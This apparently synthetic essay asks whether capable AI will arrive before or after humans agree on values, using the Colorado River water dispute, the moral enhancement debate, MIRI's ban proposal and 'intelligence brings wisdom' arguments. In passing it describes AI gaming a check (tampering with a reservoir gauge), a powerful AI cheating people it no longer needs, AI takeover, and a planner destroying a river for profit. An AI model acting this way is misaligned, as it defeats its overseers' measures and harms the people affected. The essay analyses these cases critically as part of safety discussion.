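# Whether advanced AI comes before or after human agreement on values, and what the order means for safety

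## The question and its terms

People disagree about what is good, and the institutions that settle their disagreements (courts, legislatures, treaties, markets) are slow and make mistakes. Several companies are trying to build highly capable AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. A long-running question in AI safety is whether such AI will arrive before or after people get better at agreeing, and how much the order matters.

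Suppose several towns share a water system that no longer holds enough for all of them. They ask a capable AI to run it, but they disagree about who should get less.

The Colorado River dispute is a real case of this kind, though AI has so far played no part in it. In August 2026 the US federal government announced mandatory cuts to the water Arizona, California and Nevada may draw from the river, with Arizona losing the most. The three states proposed to spread the loss among themselves, and their leaders agreed on the idea fairly quickly. According to KJZZ's *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains* (2026), by 2 December they had sent a draft to the federal government but had still not settled which farms and cities would take less.

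The trouble is mostly in California, which would have to save 440,000 acre-feet (an acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot). The Metropolitan Water District, which serves about 19 million people around Los Angeles and San Diego, had expected to provide half of the savings and farm agencies to provide the rest. It offered to pay them, but according to KJZZ's *This Colorado River plan would ease Arizona water cutbacks* (2026), they have not accepted. The Imperial Irrigation District, a farm district that uses more of the river than anyone else in the West and has strong legal rights to it, is not part of the agreement.

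An AI in charge of the water supply could forecast the snowmelt better than any current model, find leaks and draft contracts overnight. This would help, but it wouldn't settle whether a hay farmer with an old legal right should give up water to a household in San Diego.

### Intelligence, AI alignment and human alignment

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "intelligence", which in ordinary speech often implies good judgement. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it more narrowly, as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They had collected more than 70 earlier definitions, as *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) recounts, and many of the informal ones they list in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) also refer to achieving goals or doing well across many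 tasks. They also point out that an agent with no objective would show no observable intelligence. Under their definition, then, an intelligent agent must have some goal, but the goal doesn't have to be good.

Legg and Hutter expected some researchers to object, and anyone who thinks that real intelligence includes caring about the right things certainly will. The thin definition is still the better one to use here, because it leaves the interesting question open. If "intelligent" already meant "wise", then the claim that intelligence brings wisdom would be true by definition and nobody would learn anything from it. (The opposing claim, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, is the orthogonality thesis.)

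AI alignment means that an AI system reliably pursues the aims its makers or operators intended, whatever those aims are. An AI told to keep a reservoir above a certain level is misaligned if it tampers with the gauge instead. An AI that faithfully does what Metropolitan wants is aligned, even if it leaves Imperial's farmers with dry fields.

They would lack human alignment, meaning the degree to which people agree on values (moral alignment) and have institutions that settle conflicts and carry out decisions (institutional alignment). People can have one without the other. Presumably nobody in California wants an empty reservoir, but the state's water agencies still cannot agree on how to prevent one. Conversely, people with very different religions can live for generations under the same courts.

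The river example also illustrates several other terms. An AI that maximises this year's deliveries to one district has a narrow goal, one that counts few people, measures or years. A wide goal counts everyone affected, over the long term. If the deliveries ruin a fishery that the decision-makers ignored, the damage is an externality, a cost or benefit to someone whom the decision-maker leaves out. Systems thinking, which is reasoning about a whole with its feedbacks, delays and side effects, would help an AI notice the fishery but wouldn't by itself make the AI care about it. As long as the canals leak, the AI can help one user without hurting another. Once it has fixed the leaks, the remaining options lie on the tradeoff frontier, where no one can gain unless someone else loses. Value pluralists, who think that there are several real values that can conflict and have no single ranking,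 would expect some of those remaining choices to have no uniquely right answer. Lock-in would occur if the AI's first allocation became very hard for later voters to change.

### Three degrees of agreement

"People must agree first" can mean at least three things, and they differ enormously in what they demand.

The most demanding kind of agreement is on ultimate values: what a good life is, whose interests count and how much, and what to give up when two goods conflict. In the river example, farmers and city residents would have to share one view of what the water is ultimately for.

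Agreement on a procedure is less demanding. People accept a way of settling disputes and abide by the result, even when they lose. Most of the Colorado River dispute is about procedure, or at least about who may commit whom. John Berggren of Western Resource Advocates, an environmental nonprofit, explains in Wyoming Public Media's *New Colorado River rules start Oct. 1* (2026) that negotiators reach a high-level deal and then have to sell it to their own water users. Bill Hasencamp, a Metropolitan manager, told KJZZ that California's river board had got "ahead of its contractors" in this way. Nevada has sued the federal government, arguing that the Interior Department skipped legally required steps. Cohen (2026) reported in *Years of Colorado River talks failed to produce a deal* that more people began to question the process itself after the states' years of closed-door talks failed. Even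 so, the parties still agree on much of the procedure. Nevada took its complaint to court, and the new federal rules took effect on 1 October while the states were still arguing.

The least demanding degree is agreement on a single prohibition or delay. People who share neither values nor a general procedure may still agree not to do one particular thing, or not to do it yet, and they may have opposite reasons. For example, parties who cannot agree on who loses water can sometimes agree on when they have to decide. Arizona's chief negotiator, Tom Buschatzke, has suggested something similar: if every party accepts the deal in concept before the new year, the states may be able to settle the remaining details after the 1 January start date.

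None of the three requires agreement on the outcome. A farmer can think a ruling is wrong, on values the judge does not share, and still obey it. When someone claims that humanity is hopelessly divided, or that it is quite capable of cooperating, it helps to ask which degree they mean, because evidence about one degree is only weak evidence about the others.

### The possible orders

Highly capable AI, a working method of AI alignment, and enough human alignment can arrive in different orders. People argue about four combinations.

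| Order of arrival | What it would look like on the river |
|---|---|
| People align first | The water users settle who gives way, or at least who decides, and an AI then carries out the decision |
| AI first, with a working method of AI alignment | A reliable AI serves whoever sets its aims, while the users still disagree about what those aims should be |
| AI first, without a working method of AI alignment | A powerful AI runs the river on aims that nobody chose, and divided users have to try to correct it |
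| Both develop together | The users give an AI small, reversible tasks, change their rules as they learn, and widen its remit step by step |

Human agreement on values would not by itself solve AI alignment. Even if everyone in the basin agreed completely, a badly built controller could still lose their water. "Enough" agreement might mean any of the three degrees, and a society could have enough to ban one dangerous use of AI but far too little to decide what AI should do for everybody. Highly capable AI also doesn't have to arrive on a single day, which is part of what makes joint development conceivable.

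### The worry that power outruns wisdom

The concern that society adjusts too slowly to new technology is about a century old in its modern form. The American sociologist William Ogburn called it cultural lag in a 1922 book. *Cultural Lag*, by Briggle and Mitcham, lists that book as his first systematic formulation of the idea. Ogburn divided culture into material things, such as factories and machines, and the laws, customs and beliefs by which people adjust to them. He argued that the material part usually changes first and the adjustment follows late, leaving a period of maladjustment in between.

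Ogburn tried to measure such a lag, using as his main case the compensation of injured workers in the United States. By 1870 about 3.5 million American men worked in manufacturing, mining, transport and trade. He applied a death rate from 1913 of about one per thousand and estimated 3,500 fatal accidents in 1870, which he judged enough to warrant compensation laws. Most of the industrial states passed such laws only around 1915. He concluded that the law had lagged by about half a century and estimated that some 300,000 men died in industrial accidents in the forty years after 1870.

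The figures are uncertain. Ogburn acknowledged that he had no accident statistics for 1870 and used a later rate instead. The start of the lag also depends on a judgement about how many deaths are too many. Still, Germany and Austria passed compensation laws in the 1880s, so the machines did not determine the length of the delay. Ogburn allowed that people might adapt before the material change arrives, but thought that this "presumes a very high degree of planning, prediction and control," which is a fair description of what aligning first would take.

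Briggle and Mitcham argue that closing the gap takes a series of decisions about the good life and the ideal society, so it is not a simple technical matter of catching up. People who disagree about what a good life or an ideal society is will also disagree about when the gap has closed.

Two years after Ogburn's book, the philosopher Bertrand Russell located the trouble in motives rather than timing. *Icarus or The Future of Science* (Russell, 1924) was a reply to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had described an attractive future shaped by science. Russell argued that science helps those in power achieve their purposes more fully, so everything depends on what those purposes are, and he thought that those of his day were mostly bad. Science had also made possible much larger and tighter organisations, nearly all of them national, which fed the passions that groups feel towards their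 rivals. He conceded that if people pursued their own ends rationally, intelligence alone would make the world almost a paradise, since what benefits one person in the long run mostly benefits others, but he did not believe that people act that way.

Russell then imagined a technical fix in which physiologists discover a substance that makes people kind and inject the world's rulers with it. But the physiologists would have to be kind already to want to do this; otherwise they would sell their skills to armies. The same argument applies to any tool for improving people's values, because somebody with unimproved values has to decide how to use it. Russell's "only solid hope" was world domination by one group, leading gradually to an orderly world government. He expected that government to be cruel at first, and he was not sure it would be better than the collapse of civilisation. In present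 terms, he was hoping for institutional alignment by force, with moral alignment to follow if all went well.

The best-known line on the subject, "Ours is a world of nuclear giants and ethical infants," comes from Bradley's *Armistice Day Address* (1948). Omar Bradley, then Chief of Staff of the US Army, gave the speech to the Boston Chamber of Commerce on 10 November, three years after Hiroshima. People quote his proposals far less often. He wanted patient discussion and compromise, and he recalled an American offer to hand the secret of the bomb to the United Nations, provided there were guarantees and worldwide inspection. The offer failed, and he blamed those who prized secrecy and sovereignty above control of the atom. His account gives only one side, but it suggests that agreement on a single prohibition can fail over how to check compliance, even when everyone claims to want peace.

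A columnist in The Spectator (1948) quoted the passage three weeks later, observed that others had said something like it "perhaps rather often before", and asked where the way out was. Bradley's answer was democracy, but how does anyone turn totalitarians into democrats? (The column also has Bradley complaining of "too many men of science". In the reprinted address he says only "many", and his complaint is that there are too few men of God.)

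The physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, applied the worry to AI. *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (Tegmark, 2016) describes a race between the growing power of technology and the growing wisdom with which people manage it. Power accelerates because each breakthrough helps to produce the next. People have mostly gained wisdom from mistakes, inventing fire extinguishers after fire and seat belts after cars. This lag was tolerable while they could recover from their mistakes. With nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI, Tegmark argues, they may get only one attempt, so the wisdom has to come first. In effect, he treats strong AI more as a step risk, which people face once, during a transition, than as a state risk, which grows with the time they spend in a situation.

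Tegmark, crediting the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, argues that overfishing, deforestation and global warming persist because of bad Nash equilibria, situations in which no one gains by changing course alone although everyone would gain if all changed together. This diagnosis is more hopeful than Russell's in *Icarus*, since better incentives might solve the problem without a change in people's hearts. But Tegmark's "wisdom" includes both social institutions that reward cooperation and technical research on keeping AI beneficial. His main evidence that wisdom was gaining ground was the growth of that research in 2015. This is progress on AI alignment, which could continue for years without bringing any two governments closer to agreement.

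If order matters, people may try to change it. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) proposed differential technological development, which means slowing technologies that raise the danger and speeding up those that reduce it, especially those that protect against other technologies. Writers generally use the term for technology in the narrow sense, which excludes treaties and insights in ethics. It is often hard to know in advance which technologies will raise the danger and which will reduce it.

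### Four views

Some people hold that humanity must agree on values first, because an AI built by divided and short-sighted people will perpetuate their divisions and short-sightedness with more power. Others think that intelligence brings wisdom, so a sufficiently capable mind would come to care about the whole and not only one part of it. A third group wants AI first, provided that a method of AI alignment works, since such an AI could help people agree and reduce other dangers in the meantime. Still others believe that AI and human institutions must adapt together, with people correcting each in response to the other, because nobody can finish either in advance.

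## The view that people must align first

People who think humanity must align before highly capable AI arrives tend to offer several arguments at once. These arguments are easier to assess separately because they rest on different premises and require very different amounts of human agreement.

### Four arguments

One argument starts from how AI systems learn. Developers train them on human writing, which shows how people get ahead in practice as well as what they claim to admire. Most societies praise honesty and cooperation, but plenty of people in them grow rich through deceit, and the writing reflects both. Writers who make this argument in online essays compare humanity to a bad parent who lectures a child on kindness and then cheats the neighbours in front of it. They conclude that nobody can build a reliably benevolent AI until people have changed their institutions to reward decent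 behaviour.

The weakest premise here is that an AI will adopt whatever behaviour it sees succeed. A detective knows a great deal about fraud without wanting to commit any. After a model has learned from human writing, developers also train it further by rewarding some answers and penalising others, so they can try to teach it to behave better than the people who wrote that text. They may do this badly, or reward answers that please customers over answers that are true. In that case the fault lies with a company rather than humanity as a whole, and changing what a few companies reward is a much smaller job than reforming society. The argument also has little to do with agreement, since everyone could agree that lying is wrong while liars still got promoted.

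A different worry is that AI will amplify whatever aims its owners already have. The philosophers Julian Savulescu of Oxford and Ingmar Persson of Gothenburg have made this case about technology in general. In *Unfit for the future* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012), a summary of their book, they argue that human moral psychology evolved in groups of no more than about 150 people. People therefore care most about those close to them and about the near future, and feel little responsibility for harm they cause jointly with millions of others. Yet technology now lets them affect the whole planet and the distant future. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu, 2011) includes AI among the technologies that could give many more people the power to destroy life on Earth this century. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, gives the same diagnosis in the title of *We Have the Power to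 Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't*.

If this view is right, a perfectly reliable AI makes matters worse whenever its owner is short-sighted. But a court with the power to bind the owners, such as the managers of an irrigation district on the Colorado River, could reduce that danger without their becoming better people. So this argument supports agreement on a procedure, plus institutions strong enough to enforce it against whoever owns the AI.

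Developers also cannot give an AI shared values if people disagree about values. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders want a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, accepts this premise. In *Aligned to whom?*, on the website for its leaders' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI writes that people disagree enormously about right and wrong, religion, social norms and policy. MIRI does not conclude that people must settle these disagreements first. Those who do conclude this argue that any developer who goes ahead now has to pick somebody's values and impose them on everybody else.

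That follows only if a single AI has final authority over everything. Lawyers serve clients with opposed interests, and those clients only have to accept the same courts, not share a view of the good life. Many AIs could work for many people on similar terms. Agreement on ultimate values, the most demanding degree of agreement, becomes necessary only if someone builds an AI powerful enough to overrule everyone. Value pluralists would doubt that people can ever reach such agreement.

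The remaining argument is that solving AI alignment would not stop rivals from building dangerous systems. *Is AI Alignment Enough?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, supposes that researchers solve alignment today. Laboratories that do not care about alignment would carry on anyway, and one of their systems could kill more than a billion people. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, answers that whoever has the first aligned AI should use it for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else, such as destroying the specialised chips on which AI runs. According to the essay, this is just human alignment by force, so human alignment is still necessary. The essay also holds that human alignment is sufficient, because if everyone refused to switch on a dangerous AI until someone had proved it safe, people would survive even if nobody ever solved AI alignment.

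Much of this is true by definition. The essay uses "human alignment" to mean only that nobody builds or runs an AI with a high chance of killing a billion people, which already rules out deaths from such an AI. This report counts agreement on a single prohibition as the least demanding degree of agreement, although this one has to hold in every laboratory for as long as the danger lasts. The claim that AI alignment would not be enough still holds if rivals would cut safety to get ahead. Researchers have tried to model how much safety they would give up.

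### What people would do before AI arrives

Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would work out what is worth wanting before it makes choices it cannot undo. *What is existential security?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the plan from Ord's book *The Precipice*. Humanity would first reach existential security, a condition "where existential risk is low and stays low", then hold the long reflection, and then work to achieve its potential. Existential risk is the risk of a catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity's prospects.

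Existential risk must stay low throughout a long reflection because it is partly a state risk, which accumulates for as long as the world remains in a dangerous state. If the chance of existential catastrophe is one in a thousand each year and never falls, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years, a length discussed by critics of the long reflection, is less than one in 20,000. A long reflection in a dangerous world would probably end in catastrophe before anyone reached a conclusion.

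This makes Ord's plan an imperfect example of aligning first. Safety from AI is part of existential security, so humanity would have to deal with AI before the reflection began. It could do that by not building highly capable AI, or by building it with a working AI alignment method. But people could presumably use a highly capable, aligned AI to think faster, and some readers of Ord have asked why the reflection would then still need to be long.

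Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that people could postpone their big decisions in this way, because preventing pandemics and unaligned AI may take political changes that are themselves big decisions. MacAskill hopes that very well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one, and he has suggested that people might augment their intellects before reflecting. But Stocker points out that whether to augment people is one of the main questions the reflection would have to answer. Stocker also doubts that there is a single best future to find. *Long reflection*, an entry in the same forum's wiki, raises a related doubt about whether it makes sense to split humanity's strategy into two stages and rank one above the other.

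Other proposals require much less. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that on 22 October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures published a statement organised by Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in".

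The first condition concerns AI alignment and control, so scientists could meet it while the public remained bitterly divided over what superintelligence should do. Only the second concerns human alignment, and it requires public consent to the development of superintelligence rather than agreement on values. The signatories give no measure for either condition. They do not specify how large a majority counts as strong, in which countries, or who decides that the prohibition may end. The threshold for superintelligence also varies. The text beside the statement refers to AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, whereas the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most".

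The signatories show how people with different values can support one prohibition. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. They also want different things from it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Future of Life Institute that this was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far", which suggests that he would rather nobody ever built it. The institute said more than 15,000 people had signed by the end of the first day, and a later, undated count stands at 71,390. But signing takes almost no effort, and most of these people are not in a position to build superintelligence or to stop others from building it.

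The institute also published a poll of Americans. Hardin reports that 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". If he got that figure by subtracting the 5%, the poll doesn't fully support it, since someone can want regulation and still want their own country to get there first.

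*Urgent*, another forum post, credits Bengio with the advice to "get collectively wiser" and places it beside Bostrom's comparison of humanity to small children playing with a bomb. The advice is vague as a plan, but Bengio was more specific when he signed the statement. He wanted the public to have "a much stronger say" in the decisions that shape its future, and scientists to work out how to design AI systems that cannot harm people, "whether through misalignment or malicious use". He was asking for progress on both kinds of alignment, without requiring either to come first.

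### The dispute over moral enhancement

Philosophers have already had much of this argument about using drugs and genetic changes to improve people's thinking (cognitive enhancement) or their motives (moral enhancement). In 2008 Persson and Savulescu published a paper on the danger of cognitive enhancement without moral enhancement, and Harris (2010) quotes its five main claims in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*. Persson and Savulescu argued that it is much easier to do great harm than equally great good. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, allows ever smaller groups to harm millions, and they believed that in a huge population somebody will want to do so. They thought that moral enhancement on the scale needed to prevent this was not yet possible and probably would not be soon, and that until it was, faster scientific progress would be in one respect for the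 worse. They added that if safe and effective moral enhancement is ever developed, it should be compulsory.

The amplification argument is this argument applied to people who own highly capable AI instead of cognitively enhanced people. It depends heavily on the claim that harming people is easier than benefiting them, which John Harris, a British bioethicist, called totally implausible. Persson and Savulescu had cited the gunman who killed 32 people within minutes at Virginia Tech in 2007. Harris answered with the example of Jasper Schuringa, who overpowered a bomber on his flight to Detroit in 2009 and probably saved all 290 people on board about as quickly.

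Persson and Savulescu replied that anyone with a car could drive into a crowd any day, whereas hardly anyone ever gets Schuringa's opportunity, because someone else must first create a threat and the rescuer must be nearby. They also compared a life to a house of cards, which falls if anyone removes a single card. This seems right about individuals. But they also mention that pilots, doctors and chefs are responsible for hundreds of lives, and that laws and security measures discourage them from abusing this position. This favours institutions, which can often restrain people without making them morally better. Persson and Savulescu worry about cases in which a single failure of restraint would permanently end worthwhile life on Earth, which they call Ultimate Harm.

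Harris thought that reasoning was the best moral enhancement available. Racism, for instance, usually rests on false beliefs, and in his view education, public disapproval and legislation had reduced it dramatically within a century without changing anyone's biology. Persson and Savulescu agreed that knowledge helps, but they pointed to Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s as evidence that latent hostility to outsiders survives. People often know what is right and fail to do it. In *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, a chapter of their book, Persson and Savulescu (2012) add that conduct lags behind technology partly because people can quickly learn to operate a powerful machine, but every generation has to start its moral training from the beginning.

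Harris also objected that engineering virtue takes away freedom. He took from Milton's *Paradise Lost* the idea that people are free only if they are "free to fall", and argued that there is no virtue in doing what one must. Persson and Savulescu answered that someone whose good motives have been strengthened is no less free than someone who is already kind. They also proposed a thought experiment, which they defend at length in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016). A computer called the God Machine reads everyone's mind and intervenes only when someone is about to commit an atrocity such as murder, torture or rape, by changing the decision before the person notices. They grant that the machine improves no one's motives and takes away some freedom, but they think preventing such acts is worth that loss.

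Harris found the machine horrific and asked who would regulate it. Persson and Savulescu suggested that an elected assembly could review the list of acts it prevents. A few acts, such as torturing the innocent, would be locked in by design, and the machine would interfere with the assembly's decision if members moved to take them off the list. Few people would object to a permanent ban on torturing the innocent, but the machine would protect a mistaken ban just as firmly, and people with ordinary moral failings would have written the list.

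This difficulty affects the whole project. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work* (2014), a blog post about the book, presents it as a dilemma. If people design the policies for moral enhancement before they have improved, their own defects will shape the policies, but starting to enhance one another without any policies is reckless. Bertrand Russell saw the same problem with his kindness-injecting physiologists. Savulescu and Persson concede what they call the "bootstrapping problem", but answer that the situation is desperate enough to justify looking into moral enhancement anyway.

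The two sides disagreed less about order than they seemed to. Harris read his opponents as wanting to delay cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement was ready. He objected that people would keep dying in the meantime of causes that faster science could have removed. He added that better motives would not stop asteroids, new diseases or what the astronomer Martin Rees calls the global village idiot, who causes a disaster through sheer incompetence. Harris had some grounds for his reading, because the 2008 paper required moral enhancement of everybody to "accompany" the cognitive kind in order to eliminate the risk. But Persson and Savulescu denied that they wanted a pause. They asked, "Why can't we have both?", because nobody will discover how to improve people's motives biologically without a lot more science.

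Critics such as Gordon and Ragonese go further, arguing in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that putting moral enhancement first would threaten its own development. Carter and Gordon's *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* attacks the assumption that cognitive and moral enhancement are separate aims, since making someone think well already involves promoting certain moral goods. So even two philosophers who believe that the gap between power and virtue could end life on Earth do not defend a strict order. Anyone who wants to delay AI until people agree faces a similar problem if people need AI's help to agree.

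### Whether agreement has to come first

The agreement may never come. Persson and Savulescu admit that their own remedy will take time, "quite possibly too much time", and the *Statement on Superintelligence* sets no date for its prohibition to end. Some signatories presumably signed for that reason. For anyone who expects AI to cure diseases, the harm from an open-ended wait grows every day, much as Harris argued about medical research. But he accepted that caution is right when haste would kill more people than delay, so the objection is inconclusive until someone has estimated both.

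People may also agree on something bad. Savulescu and Persson illustrate this with the jury theorem, which people often cite in defence of democracy. If 10,001 voters choose independently between a right and a wrong policy, and each has a 51% chance of choosing correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a shared bias towards the near future lowers each voter's chance to 49%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. Real voters influence one another, so these figures only illustrate why "strong public buy-in" doesn't prove that a decision is good.

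Forced agreement could be worse still. Although *Is AI Alignment Enough?* argues for human alignment, it candidly warns that persuasion is far from the most common way people have achieved unity, and that achieving it worldwide in time could easily "end up worse" than extinction by AI. Its writer, who was born in the Soviet Union, recalls revolutionaries who meant to save humanity and built something crueller than what they had overthrown.

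MIRI denies that people need to agree on values at this stage. *Aligned to whom?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that developers cannot yet get any particular goal into an AI, so it makes no difference whose goals they would choose. It also argues that if they rush to build superintelligence, everyone will die. People who disagree about nearly everything else still don't want that, so they can support an international ban without first settling whose values an AI should have.

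MIRI advises world leaders to separate the question of whether to rush ahead from the question of what to do with superintelligence if somebody someday learns to build it safely. It calls the second question "a trap" for now, because asking it makes superintelligence look like a prize. A government that thinks the first builder will choose the world's values has a strong reason to race, so insisting that people settle whose values should win could make the danger worse.

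MIRI's proposal for later is called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would look for what all living people would agree on if they knew more and were more like the people they wish they were. Where they would still disagree, it would fall back on higher-level principles they share. But MIRI does not want a ban to wait for anyone to accept this proposal: "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity except the survival of humanity." By that standard, the Future of Life Institute's signatories have already packaged public consent with survival.

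MIRI's reply is strong if its factual premise is true, but many people doubt the premise. A government that puts the chance of extinction at one in ten has to weigh that chance against the medicines and wealth that AI might bring, and against the possibility that a rival builds it first. How it weighs them depends on whose interests it counts and over how many years, so disagreements about values return. A dying patient and the parent of a healthy child could accept the same odds and still want different policies. A ban also requires rivals to trust each other to comply, which is the difficulty that Bradley's story of the bomb illustrates. MIRI is right that a ban does not require agreement on ultimate values, but it does require more than a shared wish to stay alive. Governments would also have to agree roughly on how large the danger is, and accept inspections that they trust even when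 their rivals help to run them.

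## The view that intelligence brings wisdom

Some people think humans don't need to agree on values before building advanced AI, because a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out how to act well. It would understand how the parts of the world affect one another, notice harm that people overlook, and avoid causing it. If so, building AI first is the safe order, and waiting is dangerous because it leaves short-sighted people in charge of complicated systems. Alessandro Morari (2026) draws this conclusion in *Intelligence Entails Ethics* and considers failing to build superintelligence more dangerous than building it.

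Many of the people who put the view this boldly are bloggers and investors. Their posts show what people believe and why, but they aren't evidence that the view is true. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) lists the claim that a massive superintelligence will "naturally be compassionate" among the reasons people give for not worrying. The survey replies that plenty of intelligent people in sophisticated societies are not benevolent. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks intelligence and benevolence always go together, but it doesn't rule out that a much greater intelligence would be different. Judging that requires knowing how intelligence is supposed to produce good conduct, and people who hold the view explain this in very different ways.

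### How intelligence might lead to good conduct

The simplest argument for this view is that bad decisions come from bad models of the world. A farm manager who thinks only about this year's crop may not notice that the water table is falling. A more intelligent planner would be better at systems thinking and would notice. Such foresight would surely prevent many accidents, since people cause a great deal of harm they neither foresee nor want, but it wouldn't stop someone who foresees the harm and doesn't mind.

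The philosopher David Pearce, in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, tries to close this gap. He accepts that some sociopaths do well on IQ tests and don't care about the suffering they know they cause. But he thinks their knowledge of that suffering is incomplete, because fully understanding another person's pain includes knowing what it feels like. A mind that cannot do this is missing a fact about the world. Pearce's model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see someone else being touched feel the touch on their own bodies. He argues that nobody would casually hurt others if their pain felt like his own. A "full-spectrum" superintelligence would be able to feel what every sentient being feels, so it would care about them simply because it understood them.

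Pearce concedes that an AI without feelings could fill the world with bliss or misery without knowing what it was doing. G Gordon Worley III, commenting on the essay, objected that people may feel empathy only because the brain models other people with the same machinery it uses to model itself, and that an AI might model people in some other way. The blog's host answered that such an AI could take over the world but would not be a full-spectrum superintelligence. This answer preserves Pearce's definition but offers no reassurance about the AI that companies are building. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) instead treats empathy as an engineering problem, arguing that AI could become spontaneously altruistic, but only if developers build self-awareness and empathy into it as it develops.

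Others put their hope in logic, including Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori, whose paper *Safety without alignment* (2023) builds on an argument by the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth argues that anyone who acts for a purpose must think it worth pursuing, and must therefore value her own freedom and well-being, because she cannot pursue any purpose without them. He infers that she has to claim a right to both. Her only ground for claiming it is that she is an agent with purposes. Every other such agent has the same ground, so she contradicts herself if she denies them the same right. The result is his Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires every agent to respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being as well as its own. If the argument works, it applies to an AI as much as to a person.

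This approach is attractive because an AI would hold to the principle more firmly as its reasoning improved. Kornai and colleagues expect values that people impose from outside to fade as an AI develops, and they doubt that human morality would suit beings that can copy and restart themselves anyway. They also point out that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had by 2019 formalised Gewirth's argument and checked it by computer. But a proof checker can only confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, not that the premises are true. The doubtful premise is that anyone who needs freedom has a right to it. For example, an AI that needs a river's water can take it without claiming that anyone owes it the water.

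Kornai and colleagues also acknowledge what they call Hume's problem, after the philosopher David Hume, who wrote that reason is and ought to be the slave of the passions. An AI may have one part that reasons and another that pursues whatever objective its developers gave it, and something has to determine which part controls its actions. They don't claim to have solved this, but they plan to test different designs in a sandbox where the AI can operate only theorem provers. So even if Gewirth was right, someone would still have to build the AI to act on its own proofs.

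A more practical argument is that intelligent agents benefit from cooperating. In Metatrends' *Why Smarter AI May Mean Safer AI*, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis calls cooperation "the Nash equilibrium of high intelligence". He thinks an AI that deals with many people, institutions and other AIs would find that trust and trade work better than conflict. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) makes a related scholarly argument, treating morality as a set of evolved solutions to problems of cooperation and extending the idea to advanced AI.

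Game theory supports part of this view. Suppose an AI gains 3 units a year by dealing fairly with a town. If it cheats, it gains 5 units that year and only 1 in each later year, because the town stops trusting it. If the AI values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, fair dealing is worth 3/(1 − *d*) and cheating is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Fair dealing is better whenever *d* is more than one half, so a patient AI will deal fairly. But if the AI becomes so powerful that the town cannot refuse to deal with it, cheating brings 5 units every year. That is worth 5/(1 − *d*), which is more than fair dealing is worth however patient the AI is.

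The argument therefore works best while AI is too weak for us to need it. The LessWrong wiki entry *Benevolence* similarly argues that kindness to people is useful to an AI only when they are roughly as powerful as it is. Even among equals, cooperation isn't the only equilibrium, as Tegmark's example of overfishing shows.

Finally, some people hold that ethics is part of intelligence. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, an online essay, argues that a mind that can improve itself must be able to tell better from worse, and that a mind that can do this in engineering will also do it in ethics, because both depend on recognising patterns. The essay's examples of objective value include the hexagons of a honeycomb. Hexagonal cells enclose a given area with less wall than square ones (about 7% less, although the essay gives 15%), but this is an advantage only to someone who wants to save wax. An AI could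 also identify the most efficient shape for a prison without forming an opinion on who should be imprisoned.

### From predicting harm to caring about it

Morari's essay contains the fullest argument that systems thinking leads to ethics. It can be set out roughly as follows.

1. A system can control a complex world only as well as it can model it.
2. An accurate model includes the system itself, its effects on its surroundings and its dependence on them.
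3. A system with such a model will see that it would frustrate its own goals by damaging what it depends on.
4. Intelligence includes acting on what one knows, so a highly intelligent system will avoid this damage.
5. No system can ever fully replace its surroundings, so it will always depend on them.
6. Therefore a sufficiently intelligent system will care about the integrity of the whole to which it belongs.

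An AI that reasons this way will protect whatever it needs, but "the whole" also includes people and things it doesn't need. Morari describes the reasoning as accurate self-interest, not altruism. The last step of his argument, from self-interest to concern for everyone, therefore works only if everyone matters to the AI's own success.

Suppose an investment fund owns the right to pump water from a river and puts an AI planner in charge, telling it to make as much money as possible. The planner's model is perfect and includes the fish, the towns downstream and the planner's own pumps. If it pumps moderately, the river survives and the fund earns $10 million a year indefinitely. If it pumps as hard as it can, the fund earns $50 million a year for five years, and then the river collapses. At an interest rate of 5%, the moderate plan is worth $200 million today and the destructive plan is worth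 about $216 million, so the planner destroys the river.

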